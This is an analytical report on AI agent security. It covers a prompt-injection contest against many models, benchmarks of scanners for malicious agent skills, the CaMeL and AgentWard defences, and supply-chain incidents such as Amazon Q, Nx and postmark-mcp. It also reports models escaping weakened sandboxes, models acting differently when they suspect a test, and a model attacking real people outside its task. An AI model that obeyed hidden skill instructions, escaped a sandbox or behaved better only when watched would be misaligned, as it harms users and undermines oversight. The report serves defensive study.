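A per-attempt success rate understates the risk from an attacker who keeps trying. Participants succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios included in the results, and against Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. For every model, the number of successes grew roughly in proportion to the number of attempts, with no sign that attackers were running out of weaknesses to find. The rates are also lower because a successful attack required the model to hide the harmful action as well as take it. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts and hid it in roughly half of those.

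Other features of the contest made attacks easier than they would be in practice. Participants could read the whole conversation up to the point of attack and knew exactly which action to aim for. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their success rates as an upper limit for single-turn attacks. They did not test attackers who adapt over several turns, and most of the models ran with extended reasoning off.

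The researchers then replayed 2,679 of the successful attacks against every model. Attacks that had succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 worked on each of the other models 44% to 81% of the time. None of the attacks that had succeeded against Qwen3 VL 235B, one of the weaker models, worked on Claude Opus 4.5. One group of near-identical attacks succeeded in 21 scenarios and against nine models. Participants could reuse attacks across models during the contest, which may exaggerate the overlap. Even so, a company that runs two different models as a safeguard should expect less protection than if they failed independently. Dziemian and colleagues conclude that training alone won't be enough and that developers need designs that limit what an agent can do and keep untrusted text from directing it.

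This round took place in the last quarter of 2025. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists later rounds of the competition up to August 2026 and a bounty for attacks on complete agents in commercial use, so the ranking is probably out of date.

### Scanning skills before installation

Tests of component checks measure how many malicious skills a scanner catches and how many harmless ones it blocks by mistake. *MalSkillBench* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2026) contains 3,944 malicious skills and 4,000 harmless ones, which were among the most downloaded on the ClawHub registry. Of the malicious skills, 703 came from public sources and 27 from the test suites of existing scanners, and a language model generated the other 3,214.

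The researchers tested each generated skill before adding it to the collection. A coding agent loaded the skill in an isolated container while monitoring software recorded files, programs and network connections. The researchers kept the skill only if they found evidence of the intended attack. For attacks made purely of written instructions, they also accepted cases where the agent noticed the attack and refused. Those cases are a fair test of scanners, but they don't show that the skill would have harmed a well-trained agent.

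The table gives results for five of the 12 scanner configurations. The last two columns apply each scanner's measured rates to a hypothetical registry of 10,000 skills, 100 of them malicious.

| Scanner | Malicious skills caught | Harmless skills flagged | Caught, of 100 | False alarms, of 9,900 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Sentry Skill Scanner (full) | 98.4% | 23.4% | 98 | about 2,320 |
| Cisco Skill Scanner (with language model) | 92.7% | 36.6% | 93 | about 3,630 |
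| AI-Infra-Guard | 86.6% | 15.5% | 87 | about 1,530 |
| Snyk Agent Scan | 28.7% | 2.1% | 29 | about 200 |
| VirusTotal | 21.6% | 0.1% | 22 | about 10 |

The first three scanners use a language model to judge what a skill is for, and the other two look for more concrete signs, such as known malware. The first three catch more because detecting a harmful skill often requires comparing what it asks for with its stated purpose. Both attacks and normal tool setup can involve installing a helper program or requesting a password. This ambiguity also causes the false alarms. In the hypothetical registry, a reviewer using the Sentry scanner would examine about 24 harmless skills for every malicious one.

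Most scanners found attacks written as instructions harder to catch than attacks written as code. AI-Infra-Guard caught 99.2% of skills with malicious code and 74.8% of those with malicious instructions. The detailed results in *MalSkillBench* show that Sentry caught 97.6% of skills with malicious instructions, although the paper's abstract suggests that even the best scanner catches far fewer attacks of this kind.

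The ranking of scanners also depends on the test set. VirusTotal caught 87.9% of the 703 skills found in public, four times its rate on the full collection, because most of those skills delivered recognisable malware in similar ways. A buyer who looked only at that subset would choose a scanner that misses most other attacks. Tools built for related problems did badly. GuardDog, a scanner for ordinary software packages, caught 15.4% of the malicious skills, and Attention Tracker, a prompt-injection detector, flagged every skill in the collection, including the harmless ones.

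#### A gate in front of the agent

Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce the false alarms with *SkillGate*. It intercepts a skill before it reaches the agent, either when a developer installs it or when an MCP server supplies it during a session. The agent may already be running when this happens, but for the skill it is an earlier-stage control. SkillGate uses 530 search patterns to find suspicious passages, which a language model then judges.

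SkillGate caught 76.9% of 150 malicious skills written for the test and flagged 1.13% of 1,500 real harmless ones. The patterns alone caught 90% of the malicious skills but flagged 27.1% of the harmless ones. Adding the language model therefore removed 389 false alarms and let 20 more malicious skills through. Screening averaged 0.8 seconds per skill. Yang and colleagues did not measure whether developers finished their work less often with the gate in place.

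The two studies got very different results for Cisco's scanner, although both ran it with the same language model, GPT-5.4-mini. It caught 92.7% of malicious skills in *MalSkillBench* but 18.0% in the SkillGate study, where it also flagged only 0.73% of harmless skills. Yang and colleagues had set it to report only the most severe findings, which explains at least part of the gap, and the two studies also tested different skills.

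Neither study tested an attacker who adapts to the defence. Yang and colleagues assume an attacker who does not know the gate exists, and Guo and colleagues ran every scanner on a fixed collection. The defences that Nasr and colleagues broke had also performed well in static tests, and several of these scanners rely on a language model's judgement, as those defences did. Criminals who publish skills can run an open-source scanner on their own work before uploading it, so any scanner that becomes popular will probably catch a smaller share of malicious skills than it did in testing.

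In *Securing the AI Agent*, Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) describe the design of AI-Infra-Guard, a system they built at the Chinese company Tencent. They argue that an agent's tendency to misuse its tools or exceed the user's authority generally shows up only when someone interacts with it. Their system therefore tests running agents separately from its scans of skills and code.

### Separating the plan from the data

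Another approach is to design the agent so that when hostile text fools a model, as it sometimes will, that model can't choose the agent's actions. The best-known example is CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues at Google, Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich described in 2025 in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*. Designers have to build this restriction in from the start, and ordinary software then enforces it on every run, so the approach combines lifecycle security with runtime control.

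CaMeL uses two models. The first receives the user's request but none of the content the agent collects, and writes a short program for the task. The second, which has no tools, extracts the values the program needs from emails, web pages and other untrusted content. Separate software runs the program, records where every value came from, and checks each tool request against a security policy.

Suppose a user asks the agent to send Monday's minutes to the address in Ana's latest email. The first model writes a program that finds the email, extracts the address, finds the minutes and sends them. If the email also contains a hidden instruction to forward the whole inbox, the agent doesn't forward it, because the program has no step for that and the model that read the instruction can't add one.

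The email can still supply the wrong address, so CaMeL tracks the origin of each value. The software records that the address came from an email, and the policy might allow the message only if the recipient already has permission to read the minutes. Otherwise, the software can stop or ask the user.

On AgentDojo, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks with its security guarantees in force, compared with 84% for an agent with no defence. That is about one task lost for every 12 the undefended agent completed. If the policy and the software enforcing it are correct, CaMeL blocks the actions the policy forbids, however persuasive the hostile text is. This distinguishes it from the 12 defences that Nasr and colleagues attacked, which did not include CaMeL.

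The design doesn't suit some useful tasks. If a user asks an agent to do whatever a colleague's email requests, the first model can't write the program without knowing what the email contains. People also have to write the policies, and a cautious policy means more approval prompts. The separation also doesn't protect the content of an answer. A dishonest review can still distort a summary of reviews, because the user asked the agent to produce that summary.

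### Several layers during a run

Unlike CaMeL, which is built around one idea, *AGENTWARD* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) combines several weaker checks. It adds five layers to OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent. These check first the agent's skills and settings, then incoming content, changes to its memory, its proposed decisions and finally its commands. The layers share warnings, so a suspicion too weak to justify blocking at one point can lead to stricter treatment later.

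Two attacks demonstrate this. In the first, the opening scan flags a malicious skill as suspicious but finds too little evidence to block it. During an ordinary programming task, the agent then moves towards reading a sensitive file and sending it out. The decision layer detects that this goes beyond the user's request, and the last layer blocks the action. In the second, the agent receives hostile content from a web page and tries to save the instructions in its long-term memory. The memory layer blocks the change, so the instructions can't influence later sessions.

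The design is plausible, and these cases show how its layers can work together. But Zhang and colleagues don't report a success rate over a larger set of attacks, how many false alarms occurred, or how many ordinary tasks failed because of a block. Without those figures, the results aren't enough to estimate how often the layers succeed or how much harm they would prevent. In the prototype, the decision layer is a language model and the command layer searches for dangerous patterns. An adaptive attacker might get past either, and the shared warnings could spread one false alarm through a whole session.

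### Models in a weakened sandbox

*Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O’Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes an Anthropic evaluation that gives a model a routine task in a deliberately weakened sandbox and leaves something outside that would help it finish. Recent Claude models reached outside in between a fifth and a third of cases. Simple measures at deployment cut this by up to 96%. The measures the paper discusses include describing the sandbox and its rules to the model and giving it a tool for reporting weaknesses.

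Once outside, recent models also behaved in misaligned ways far less often than earlier ones. Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 also improved. Anthropic released the model in November 2026, and it was less likely to escape sandboxes in the company's controlled tests.

These gains come from work done before release. If they carry over to real use, a model that finds a hole in its sandbox will more often choose not to exploit it, so the sandbox's flaws will matter less. Whether they carry over depends on whether the model behaves the same way when it doesn't think anyone is testing it.

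### When the model suspects a test

A model that recognises that it is being tested may behave better than it would in deployment. The misbehaviour rate that testers observe is then a weighted average of two rates, one for scenarios in which the model suspects a test and one for the rest.

The misbehaviour rate that testers observe is a weighted average of the rate when the model suspects a test and the rate when it doesn't, so testers can't tell from it alone how often an unsuspecting model misbehaves. Suppose a model suspects a test in 90% of scenarios and testers observe misbehaviour in 3% of all scenarios. If the model never misbehaves when suspicious, all the misbehaviour comes from the other 10% of scenarios, where the rate is 0.03 / 0.10, or 30%. If suspicion makes no difference, the rate there is 3%.

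A model can suspect a test without acting on the suspicion, so one that never misbehaves when suspicious is an extreme case. In the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) discusses Anthropic's figures on how often suspicion affects a model's behaviour. Investigators examined Mythos 5.2's internals for signs of test awareness, and in 43% of audit transcripts they linked this awareness to a concrete choice by the model. The figure for Opus 5.5 was 36%. But cheema points out that Anthropic gives little indication of whether awareness made behaviour better or worse, or by how much.

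It can make behaviour worse. After an earlier model, Mythos 5, attacked real people outside its assigned task during a UK AISI test in July 2026, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the situation in simulations. The model often decided that its targets were part of the simulation and gave invalid reasons for thinking so. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies. They recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

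Good behaviour in a pre-release test is therefore only weakly reassuring if the model suspected it was being tested, but misbehaviour is a reason for concern whatever the model believed. Testers can get stronger evidence by making scenarios more realistic and by comparing runs in which the model suspected a test with runs in which it didn't. That comparison is difficult when the model suspects a test in nearly all runs.

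Tests of the boundary do not have this problem, because a firewall blocks a forbidden address whatever the model believes. Monitoring is more vulnerable. It often uses one model to review another's actions and written reasoning, and UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports, based on pre-release tests, that several of the properties that make such review possible are weakening. Järviniemi and colleagues add that a model that gives invalid justifications for its actions may be harder to monitor. The trend that makes pre-release testing less informative may therefore also weaken monitoring, one of the runtime controls that would have to compensate.

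### Both kinds of control on the same attacks

None of these experiments tested a component check and an execution limit against the same attacks, first separately and then together. AgentWard comes closest, since its first case passes through both, but two worked examples can't show how much each control contributes. The measured rates can't replace such an experiment, because a scanner's catch rate on skills and a model's resistance to hostile emails describe different attacks, and no study here measured how much harm an intact sandbox prevents.

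These tests do not measure how often two controls fail on the same attacks, so their separate success rates cannot show how many attacks would get past both. The Sentry scanner missed 64 of the 3,944 malicious skills in *MalSkillBench*. Suppose a sandbox would stop 90% of the whole collection. If the two controls failed independently, about six skills would get past both. All 64 could get through if the skills the scanner missed do their damage through permitted access, as a translation tool that copies contracts does. None would get through if the sandbox stopped every skill the scanner missed.

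Researchers could compare these defences using materials they already have. *MalSkillBench* includes thousands of skills whose effects have been observed in a container. They could run these skills with no defence, with only a scanner, with only a sandbox and egress control, and with all three, and count the harms in each case. Running ordinary tasks under the same four conditions would show how much each control reduces the work agents finish. Letting an attacker revise the skills after each round would make the results more relevant to a registry open to anyone.

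## Scans of public skill and tool registries

About half the skills in *MalSkillBench* are malicious because its makers assembled it that way. In a public registry, where almost anyone can publish, researchers have to scan the skills to estimate what share are malicious. The registries are large. *Skill or Threat?* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that skills.sh alone listed more than 1.3 million skills on 18 October 2026.

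### From a registry to a list of malicious skills

Experts can't read every skill. In *Agent Skills in the Wild* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), reviewers spent 15 to 30 minutes on each skill they read. At 15 minutes each, 1.3 million skills would take one person about 160 working years. Researchers therefore use automatic checks to narrow the collection, and experts review what remains.

For *Do Not Mention This to the User*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected 98,380 skills in January 2026 from two registries, skills.rest and skillsmp.com. They analyzed the skills in three stages, beginning with static screening, which examines a skill without running it. They searched scripts for signs such as disguised code or password collection, and used a language model to check the written instructions for attempts to manipulate the agent. This left 4,287 suspicious skills, or 4.4%.

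The researchers then ran each of these in an isolated container stocked with fake passwords and access keys, and recorded its files, commands and network connections. In 762 cases they saw a warning sign, such as a fake password going to an outside server. Two researchers examined the code and logs of all 762, and counted a skill as malicious only if both judged it so. They confirmed 157, or 0.16% of the collection. Most of the other 605 were legitimate tools that do similar things, such as password managers and security-testing programs.

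This method misses some attacks, and the researchers call their count of 157 malicious skills a lower bound. Each run lasted at most 60 seconds, so a skill that waited longer could pass. When the researchers rechecked 413 of the 4,130 candidates they had not confirmed, 1.9% were attacks that unfold over several sessions. At that rate, the 4,130 would include about 80 such attacks, which would raise the malicious share to 0.24%. Another 93.2% of the sample contained triggers that had not gone off during the test, and the researchers don't say how many of those were malicious. They also didn't run the 94,093 skills that passed static screening.

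Yang, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs*, reviewed the same 157 skills for whether each skill's author meant to harm the user, and judged only 95 malicious. They reclassified the other 62 as benign, risky without ill intent, or too ambiguous to call. The registries had removed all 157, which Liu, Chen and colleagues treat as independent confirmation. But a registry loses little by removing a doubtful skill, so removal is weaker evidence than a second review. With 95 malicious skills, the malicious share is about 0.1%.

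### Vulnerable skills and malicious skills

A malicious skill is built to harm its user, while a vulnerable one has a weakness that could lead to harm even if its author is honest. For example, a skill that always installs the newest version of another package is vulnerable because an attacker who takes over that package can change what the skill does. Surveys of vulnerabilities produce much larger numbers than counts of malicious skills.

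Liu, Wang and colleagues found at least one vulnerability in 26.1% of the 31,132 skills they analysed. They had collected 42,447 skills in December 2025, then removed duplicates, very short skills and others they could not use. Later writers, including Bhardwaj (2026) in *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills*, mistakenly apply the 26.1% figure to all 42,447. The team counted malicious code, careless code and merely risky patterns as vulnerabilities because its software could not reliably tell them apart. In a check against 200 skills that people had labelled, 86.7% of the software's positive results were correct, and it found 82.5% of the vulnerable skills. The team estimates that the true share of vulnerable skills is between 23% and 30%.

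The same study found patterns "strongly suggesting malicious intent" in 5.2% of skills. That is 32 times the share that Liu, Chen and colleagues confirmed as malicious when they scanned the same two registries a month later. The two teams share several members. The registries were growing fast, but most of the gap probably comes from the standard of proof. The first study matched patterns, while Liu, Chen and colleagues also required suspicious behaviour in a test run and the agreement of two reviewers.

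Snyk (2026), which sells security software, audited 3,984 skills from skills.sh and ClawHub in February 2026. It found at least one flaw in 1,467 (36.82%) and a critical flaw in 534 (13.4%). Human reviewers confirmed malicious payloads in 76 (1.9%). Snyk nevertheless described all 1,467 as malicious payloads in its headline, about 19 times the confirmed number. Many of the flaws were side effects of useful features. For example, 17.7% of ClawHub skills fetched content from outside sources, which exposes an agent to indirect prompt injection but is often the skill's purpose.

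Automated scans can't establish how many skills are malicious either. *Context Matters* (Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) reports that the scanners on two marketplaces flagged from 3.8% to 41.9% of skills. When the researchers compared five scanners on the same 27,111 skills, at least one scanner flagged 8,402 of them, but all five flagged only 33. They then took 2,887 cases that two scanners had flagged and compared each skill with the software project it came from. Only 15 of these flagged cases (0.52%) still looked suspicious. That share may be too low because an attacker could build a convincing project around a malicious skill.

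### The attack on ClawHub

The Hacker News (2026) describes ClawHub as the marketplace where users of the OpenClaw agent find and install skills. According to Snyk, in early February 2026 anyone with a file of instructions and a week-old GitHub account could publish there without a security review or a signature.

The security company Secure Blink dates the first malicious uploads on ClawHub to 27–29 January and counts more than 230 by 1 February. Koi (2026), another security company, then audited all 2,857 skills on ClawHub and found 341 malicious ones. It attributed 335 of them to a single campaign it named ClawHavoc. The skills posed as cryptocurrency tools, video summarisers and software updaters, and some had names that were misspellings of "ClawHub". Their instructions told users to first install another program, which stole passwords and cryptocurrency wallets.

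By 16 February, Koi's count had risen to 824 malicious skills, and the marketplace had grown to more than 10,700 skills. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) reports that the security company Antiy had traced at least 1,184 malicious skills to twelve accounts by 5 February, including 677 published by one account. Bhardwaj notes that Antiy counted packages in ClawHub's historical repository. These may include skills that were no longer listed, so dividing 1,184 by the number of live listings would not give a meaningful share.

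ClawHub added its checks in stages. OpenClaw's creator introduced a way for users to report skills on 2–3 February, and by March the marketplace was running VirusTotal and a scanner based on a language model. *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) describes a later process in which three scanners examine each skill before publication and a language model weighs their findings along with information about the skill's origin. Signing was still only a proposal. In November, Yang, Ying and colleagues listed scanners from NVIDIA and Tencent on ClawHub alongside its own, but none on skillsmp.com or skills.rest, where the 157 malicious skills had appeared.

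On 31 May 2026, ClawHub's automated process rated 206 of 67,453 skills (0.3%) as malicious. That is far below Koi's 11.9% in February, but the drop doesn't show how well the new checks worked. The marketplace had grown almost 24-fold, so the original 341 malicious skills would have made up only 0.5% of it. Koc and colleagues, who work for the OpenClaw Foundation and NVIDIA, don't present the verdicts as an estimate of how common malicious skills are.

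The process also rated 25,504 skills, or 38%, as suspicious. In a crawl that Yang, Ying and colleagues reported in November, NVIDIA's scanner advised against installing 45.8% of ClawHub's skills. Users who followed that advice would give up nearly half the marketplace, so many will probably learn to ignore it, as they may with frequent approval prompts.

A clean result is not much more informative. *After the Party* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) found that ClawHub's three scanners disagreed on 23,702 of the 61,990 skills they had all checked by June. Two people also judged 180 skills without seeing the scanners' results. From these judgments, the researchers estimated that about 24% of the skills no scanner had flagged in the small pool they sampled still needed human review. Needing review is a broader standard than being malicious, and the pool may not represent the whole marketplace.

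### Why the malicious share ranges from 0.1% to 12%

At the high end of the range, Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, cites an early Bitdefender estimate that about 17% of the OpenClaw skills Bitdefender analysed were malicious. At the low end, *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (Etteib, Lunghi and Bissyandé, 2026) scanned about 134,000 skills on three marketplaces and confirmed 131 as malicious, or about 0.1%. Its detector was set to raise few false alarms, so it probably missed some malicious skills.

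| Study | Registries and date | Skills | Malicious | Share | Basis for the count |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| Koi | ClawHub, 1 February 2026 | 2,857 | 341 | 11.9% | A researcher validated the findings |
| Snyk | ClawHub and skills.sh, 5 February | 3,984 | 76 | 1.9% | People confirmed the payloads |
| Koc and colleagues | ClawHub, 31 May | 67,453 | 206 | 0.31% | Automated verdict |
| Liu, Chen and colleagues | skills.rest and skillsmp.com, January | 98,380 | 157 | 0.16% | Test runs and two reviewers |
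| Etteib and colleagues | Lobehub, skills.sh and ClawHub, by June | about 134,000 | 131 | 0.10% | People reviewed flagged skills |

ClawHavoc accounts for most of the difference between 11.9% and 0.16%. Without the 335 ClawHavoc skills, Koi's audit would have found 6 malicious skills among 2,522, or 0.24%. The count by Liu, Chen and colleagues also depends heavily on one attacker, who made 54.1% of the malicious skills by impersonating 85 brands. Without that attacker's skills, 72 remain and the share falls to 0.07%.

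The studies scanned different registries at different times, which explains why only one of them found ClawHavoc. Liu, Chen and colleagues collected their skills in January, the month the campaign began, and did not scan ClawHub. The registries they used index public code repositories automatically and so list far more skills, which also lowers any percentage calculated from the total.

The scans also defined malicious skills differently. Koi counted skills that directed a person to malware. The January study required suspicious behaviour in a container, where no person was present to follow an instruction to install something, so it might have missed some ClawHavoc skills even if it had scanned ClawHub. Snyk reported a much lower share than Koi for largely the same marketplace in the same week, partly because it used a stricter standard of proof. Its software flagged suspicious downloads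 in 10.9% of ClawHub skills, close to Koi's figure, but its malicious total includes only the 76 payloads that people confirmed.

Copies can inflate the totals further. Yang, Ying and colleagues took 703 malicious skills from public sources for *MalSkillBench*, but only 193 remained after they removed duplicates. Counting copies makes sense for estimating how likely a user is to come across a malicious listing, but it exaggerates the number of different attacks a scanner has to recognise.

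The highest shares come from companies that sell security products. Koi announced its own skill scanner in the same report as its findings, and the study co-written by NVIDIA staff includes a scanner that NVIDIA makes. The paper that reported the 26.1% figure lists its first author's affiliation as Quantstamp, a blockchain security company. These interests are a reason to examine the definitions closely, though Koi also published the names of all 341 skills so others could check them.

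Because a few accounts published most of the malicious skills, limits on publishers might have helped as much as better scanning. A cap on uploads from new accounts would have slowed the account that published 677 of them. A determined attacker could still have opened more accounts, because no marketplace tied publication to a verified identity, according to *Towards Secure Agent Skills*.

### Tools on MCP servers

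*How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026), the largest study of MCP servers, classified 177,436 public tools by what they can do, but did not assess whether they are malicious. The tools were created between November 2024 and February 2026. Some only read or analyse information, while action tools change something outside the agent, for example by editing a file or sending an email. Action tools rose from 27% to 65% of estimated use over that period, mainly because of general-purpose tools that let an agent control a browser or a whole computer.

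Stein estimated use from downloads, which were available for 3,854 servers, and could not see whether agents then called the tools. The 65% is a share of use, not of the tools on offer. Still, as more agents gain action tools, the average damage from a compromise, *D* in the earlier formula, is likely to rise even if compromises become no more frequent.

There is less evidence on malicious servers than on malicious skills. *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* (2025) collected 67,057 servers from five registries in mid-2025. Liu, Wang and colleagues cite an earlier study that found vulnerabilities in 7.2% of servers and "tool poisoning" (harmful instructions in a tool's description) in 5.5%. They don't say how that study confirmed its cases, so its 5.5% can't be compared directly with the 0.16% for skills. Remote servers are also harder to scan, because an outsider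 may see a tool's description but not the code behind it.

### Exposure, harm and the sandbox

Scans can identify dangerous skills and tools in a registry before any agent runs them, but they don't measure how many people were harmed. Xiong and Zhang found that the most popular tenth of ClawHub's skills received 47% of all downloads, while half the skills had 515 or fewer. One malicious skill near the top could therefore reach more people than hundreds near the bottom. Download counts are also an unreliable guide to harm, because the ClawHavoc attackers inflated theirs and a download doesn't prove that anyone used the skill. Snyk doesn't assume that every malicious skill led to a compromise.

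These studies also did not test whether an ordinary user's sandbox would have prevented the harm, and the answer probably varies by case. If an agent installed ClawHavoc's fake program inside a sandbox that held no passwords, the malware might have found nothing to steal. But if the user installed it by hand, as some of the instructions asked, a sandbox around the agent would have made no difference. A review before publication could have protected the user in both cases.

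Of the 157 skills that Liu, Chen and colleagues confirmed as malicious, 110 downloaded and ran outside code without trying to override the agent's instructions. Egress control could stop many of these if the attacker's address was not on the approved list. Another skill told the agent to copy every email to an attacker and not to mention it to the user. An agent allowed to send email can do this from inside a sandbox, so a reviewer who reads the skill's instructions has a better chance of stopping it.

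Like remote tools, skills can change after a review. Holzbauer and colleagues found 121 listed skills whose files were in seven abandoned GitHub repositories that a stranger could have taken over. The most popular of these on skills.sh had 2,032 downloads. Anyone who installed one after a takeover would have received the attacker's version. ClawHub reduces this risk by storing and distributing its own copy of each skill, and the researchers recommended that the affected registries do the same.

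## Incidents that came through the software supply chain

The reports maintainers publish after an attack are the best evidence of what happens to people who install a malicious component. Five incidents between July 2025 and October 2026 have enough of this evidence to compare. Three involved npm, the main public registry for JavaScript packages. Anyone with a project's publishing token, which is a secret key, can release a new version on npm under the project's name. A package can include a script that runs as soon as someone installs it.

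In most of these incidents, the attacker tampered with part of an agent, such as a tool or the extension that connects it to a code editor. The attack on Nx instead went through software unrelated to agents, but the attacker's code tried to use any agent already installed on the victim's computer.

### Amazon Q: malicious code in an official release

Amazon Q Developer is a coding agent from Amazon Web Services (AWS). According to AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025), the build system for the agent's editor extension held an access token with overly broad permissions. An attacker used the token to add code to the extension's public source repository, and the release process automatically included that code in version 1.84.0. SC Media's *Amazon Q extension for VS Code reportedly injected with ‘wiper’ prompt* (2025) dates the release to 17 July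 2025. People had installed the extension more than 964,000 times since its launch, though not everyone received this version.

JFrog's *Amazon Q VS Code Extension Compromised with Malicious Code* (2025) describes how an attacker tampered with part of the agent, adding code that was meant to call the installed agent and prompt it to wipe the user's computer and cloud resources. AWS found that a syntax error had stopped the code from running, so it changed nothing in customers' environments.

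In its first notice, on 23 July, AWS credited outside researchers with reporting the tampering. The company replaced the token, deleted the code and released version 1.85.0, but its bulletin doesn't mention any change to how it reviews releases. A narrower token or a careful review before release might have prevented the attack, although this is an inference from AWS's account. The incident doesn't show whether runtime controls would have stopped the code, because the code failed before it reached any.

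### Nx: malware that tried to use installed agents

Nx is a set of tools for building software, with about six million installs a week. On 26 August 2025, an attacker published malicious versions of several Nx packages, which stayed on npm for about four hours. *S1ngularity* (Strumpflohner), the maintainers' post-mortem, traces the attack to an automated workflow that let an outsider's submission run commands with the project's permissions. The attacker used this flaw to steal the publishing token.

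Safety's *Attack on NPM targets developers using Nx Build Ecosystem* reports that a security researcher, Adnan Khan, publicly pointed out the flaw on 21 August, about six hours after it entered the project. The maintainers tried to remove it the next day but left it reachable, and the attacker took the token two days later.

The malicious Nx releases lacked the provenance records that genuine releases carried. This helped the maintainers recognise them, but npm installed them anyway because nothing required a record. A user reported the problem about two hours after the first malicious version appeared. By then, some developers had received the malware without choosing to install it. Safety found that Nx's own editor extension had fetched it automatically.

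*s1ngularity's Aftermath*, an analysis by the cloud security company Wiz, found that the attack published secrets belonging to more than 1,700 users, including over 2,000 working passwords and keys. More than a day after GitHub took down the leaked files, almost 90% of the stolen GitHub tokens still worked. Attackers then used stolen tokens to make public over 6,700 private code repositories from at least 480 accounts. Cancelling the tokens sooner would probably have prevented much of this later exposure, though Wiz does not estimate how much.

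The malware collected tokens directly and also tried to use any Claude, Gemini or Amazon Q agent on the machine to search for more files. It started the agents with their approval prompts switched off. About half the victims had at least one of these agents, but fewer than a quarter of the attempts to use one succeeded. Claude refused almost a quarter of the requests, and some Claude runs stopped because switching off the prompts itself needed approval. Almost a quarter of the Gemini runs failed because, by default, Gemini could work only in certain folders. The files exposed by the successful attempts contained fewer than 100 working secrets.

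The limits on the agents therefore worked fairly well, but they prevented little of the harm because the install script could read most of the valuable tokens itself. Stopping that would have required a sandbox that contained the installation as well as the agent.

Nx has since stopped using long-lived npm tokens. A person must now approve each release, and the tools check the provenance of the latest version before running it. The maintainers also removed automatic installation from the editor extension.

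### postmark-mcp: a tool that changed after 15 versions

Postmark is a service for sending email. In September 2025, a developer with no connection to the company copied its MCP server and published the copy on npm as postmark-mcp. Koi, which discovered the attack, found that the first 15 versions worked properly but version 1.0.16 secretly sent the developer a copy of every email. Postmark confirmed that it had never published its server on npm.

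ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* (2025) dates the first upload to 15 September and the malicious version to 17 September. If those dates are right, all 15 harmless versions came out within about two days, which is hard to reconcile with Koi's description that the tool had become part of developers' daily work. A public database of malicious packages listed the package nine days after the malicious release (OSV, *MAL-2025-47604*, 2025).

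The number of victims is unknown. Koi assumed that a fifth of the 1,500 copies downloaded each week were in use, and guessed that about 300 organisations were leaking between 3,000 and 15,000 emails a day. But The Hacker News (2025) reports only 1,643 downloads in total. The developer deleted the package after Koi made contact, but every installed copy kept running. Since the maintainer was the attacker, nobody fixed the package, and users had to remove it and replace any passwords they had sent by email.

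Users who had pinned an earlier version would have been protected, as would anyone who had checked Postmark's documentation for its official tools. A signature check would not have blocked the release, because it came from the tool's own developer. An egress rule might also have failed, since the hidden copies probably left through the same email service as the genuine messages. A rule restricting recipients would have been more likely to stop them. These are inferences from how the tool worked, and no published account has tested them. Attackers have since used a similar method with skills. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* describes copied skills to which malicious code was later added.

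### Cline: an agent in the build system

Cline is a coding agent. In December 2025, its developers set up Claude to sort incoming bug reports. Cline's *Post-mortem* explains that anyone could file a report and that Claude could run commands while reading it. Claude had only read access to the code, but it shared temporary storage with the process that published releases, so an attacker who hijacked Claude had a route to the publishing tokens.

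Khan, who had spotted the flaw at Nx, reported this one on 1 January 2026. Cline did not address the report until Khan made the problem public on 9 February. It then removed the agent within 30 minutes. The developers replaced the tokens for their editor extensions but deleted the wrong npm token. They checked a management page that showed no active tokens, unaware that it didn't list the exposed one.

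On 17 February someone used that token to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line tool, and the release stayed available for about eight hours. The only change was a script that installed OpenClaw, the agent whose ClawHub marketplace had been full of malicious skills earlier that month. The security company StepSecurity estimated that the release was downloaded roughly 4,000 times (The Hacker News, 2026). Cline found no stolen data or malicious code, and considers OpenClaw harmless. But installing an agent the user didn't ask for may still be harmful, because an attacker could take it over.

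The post-mortem credits Khan with finding the vulnerability but doesn't name whoever noticed the unauthorised release. Cline removed the bug-sorting agent and stopped using long-lived npm tokens. Its developers now check that a credential has been revoked by testing it instead of trusting a dashboard. Cline is also setting deadlines for answering vulnerability reports.

### Cursor: a supplier's key and a tampered extension

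The best-documented case from the second half of 2026 began at Fireworks AI, a company that runs AI models for other businesses. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, had given Fireworks a key to stored traces, or records of earlier coding agent sessions. Cursor's *An update on our recent security incident* reports that an attacker obtained the key through Fireworks and copied the traces. A few contained credentials that Cursor had failed to remove. The attacker used these to get into some of Cursor's business software and found more credentials there, including one that gave access to the cache, or temporary store, from which Cursor's marketplace delivers editor extensions.

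On 29 October the attacker placed a tampered copy of Anthropic's Claude Code extension in the cache, where it stayed for about 11 hours and reached at most 5,000 users. *A backdoored extension and malicious instruction files in AI coding tools* (2026) notes that Cursor updates extensions automatically by default, so some users may have received the tampered copy without doing anything. The malicious code ran when the extension loaded, even if the user never opened Claude Code, so the agent's approval prompts and shell sandbox did not apply to it.

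According to Cursor's *Security notice*, the extension sent the attacker details of the computer and tried to set up remote access. The remote login setup failed on most machines because the malicious code had errors and the setup needed administrator rights that the editor didn't have. The extension still left the attacker's key and background scripts behind, so removing it was not always enough to clean a machine.

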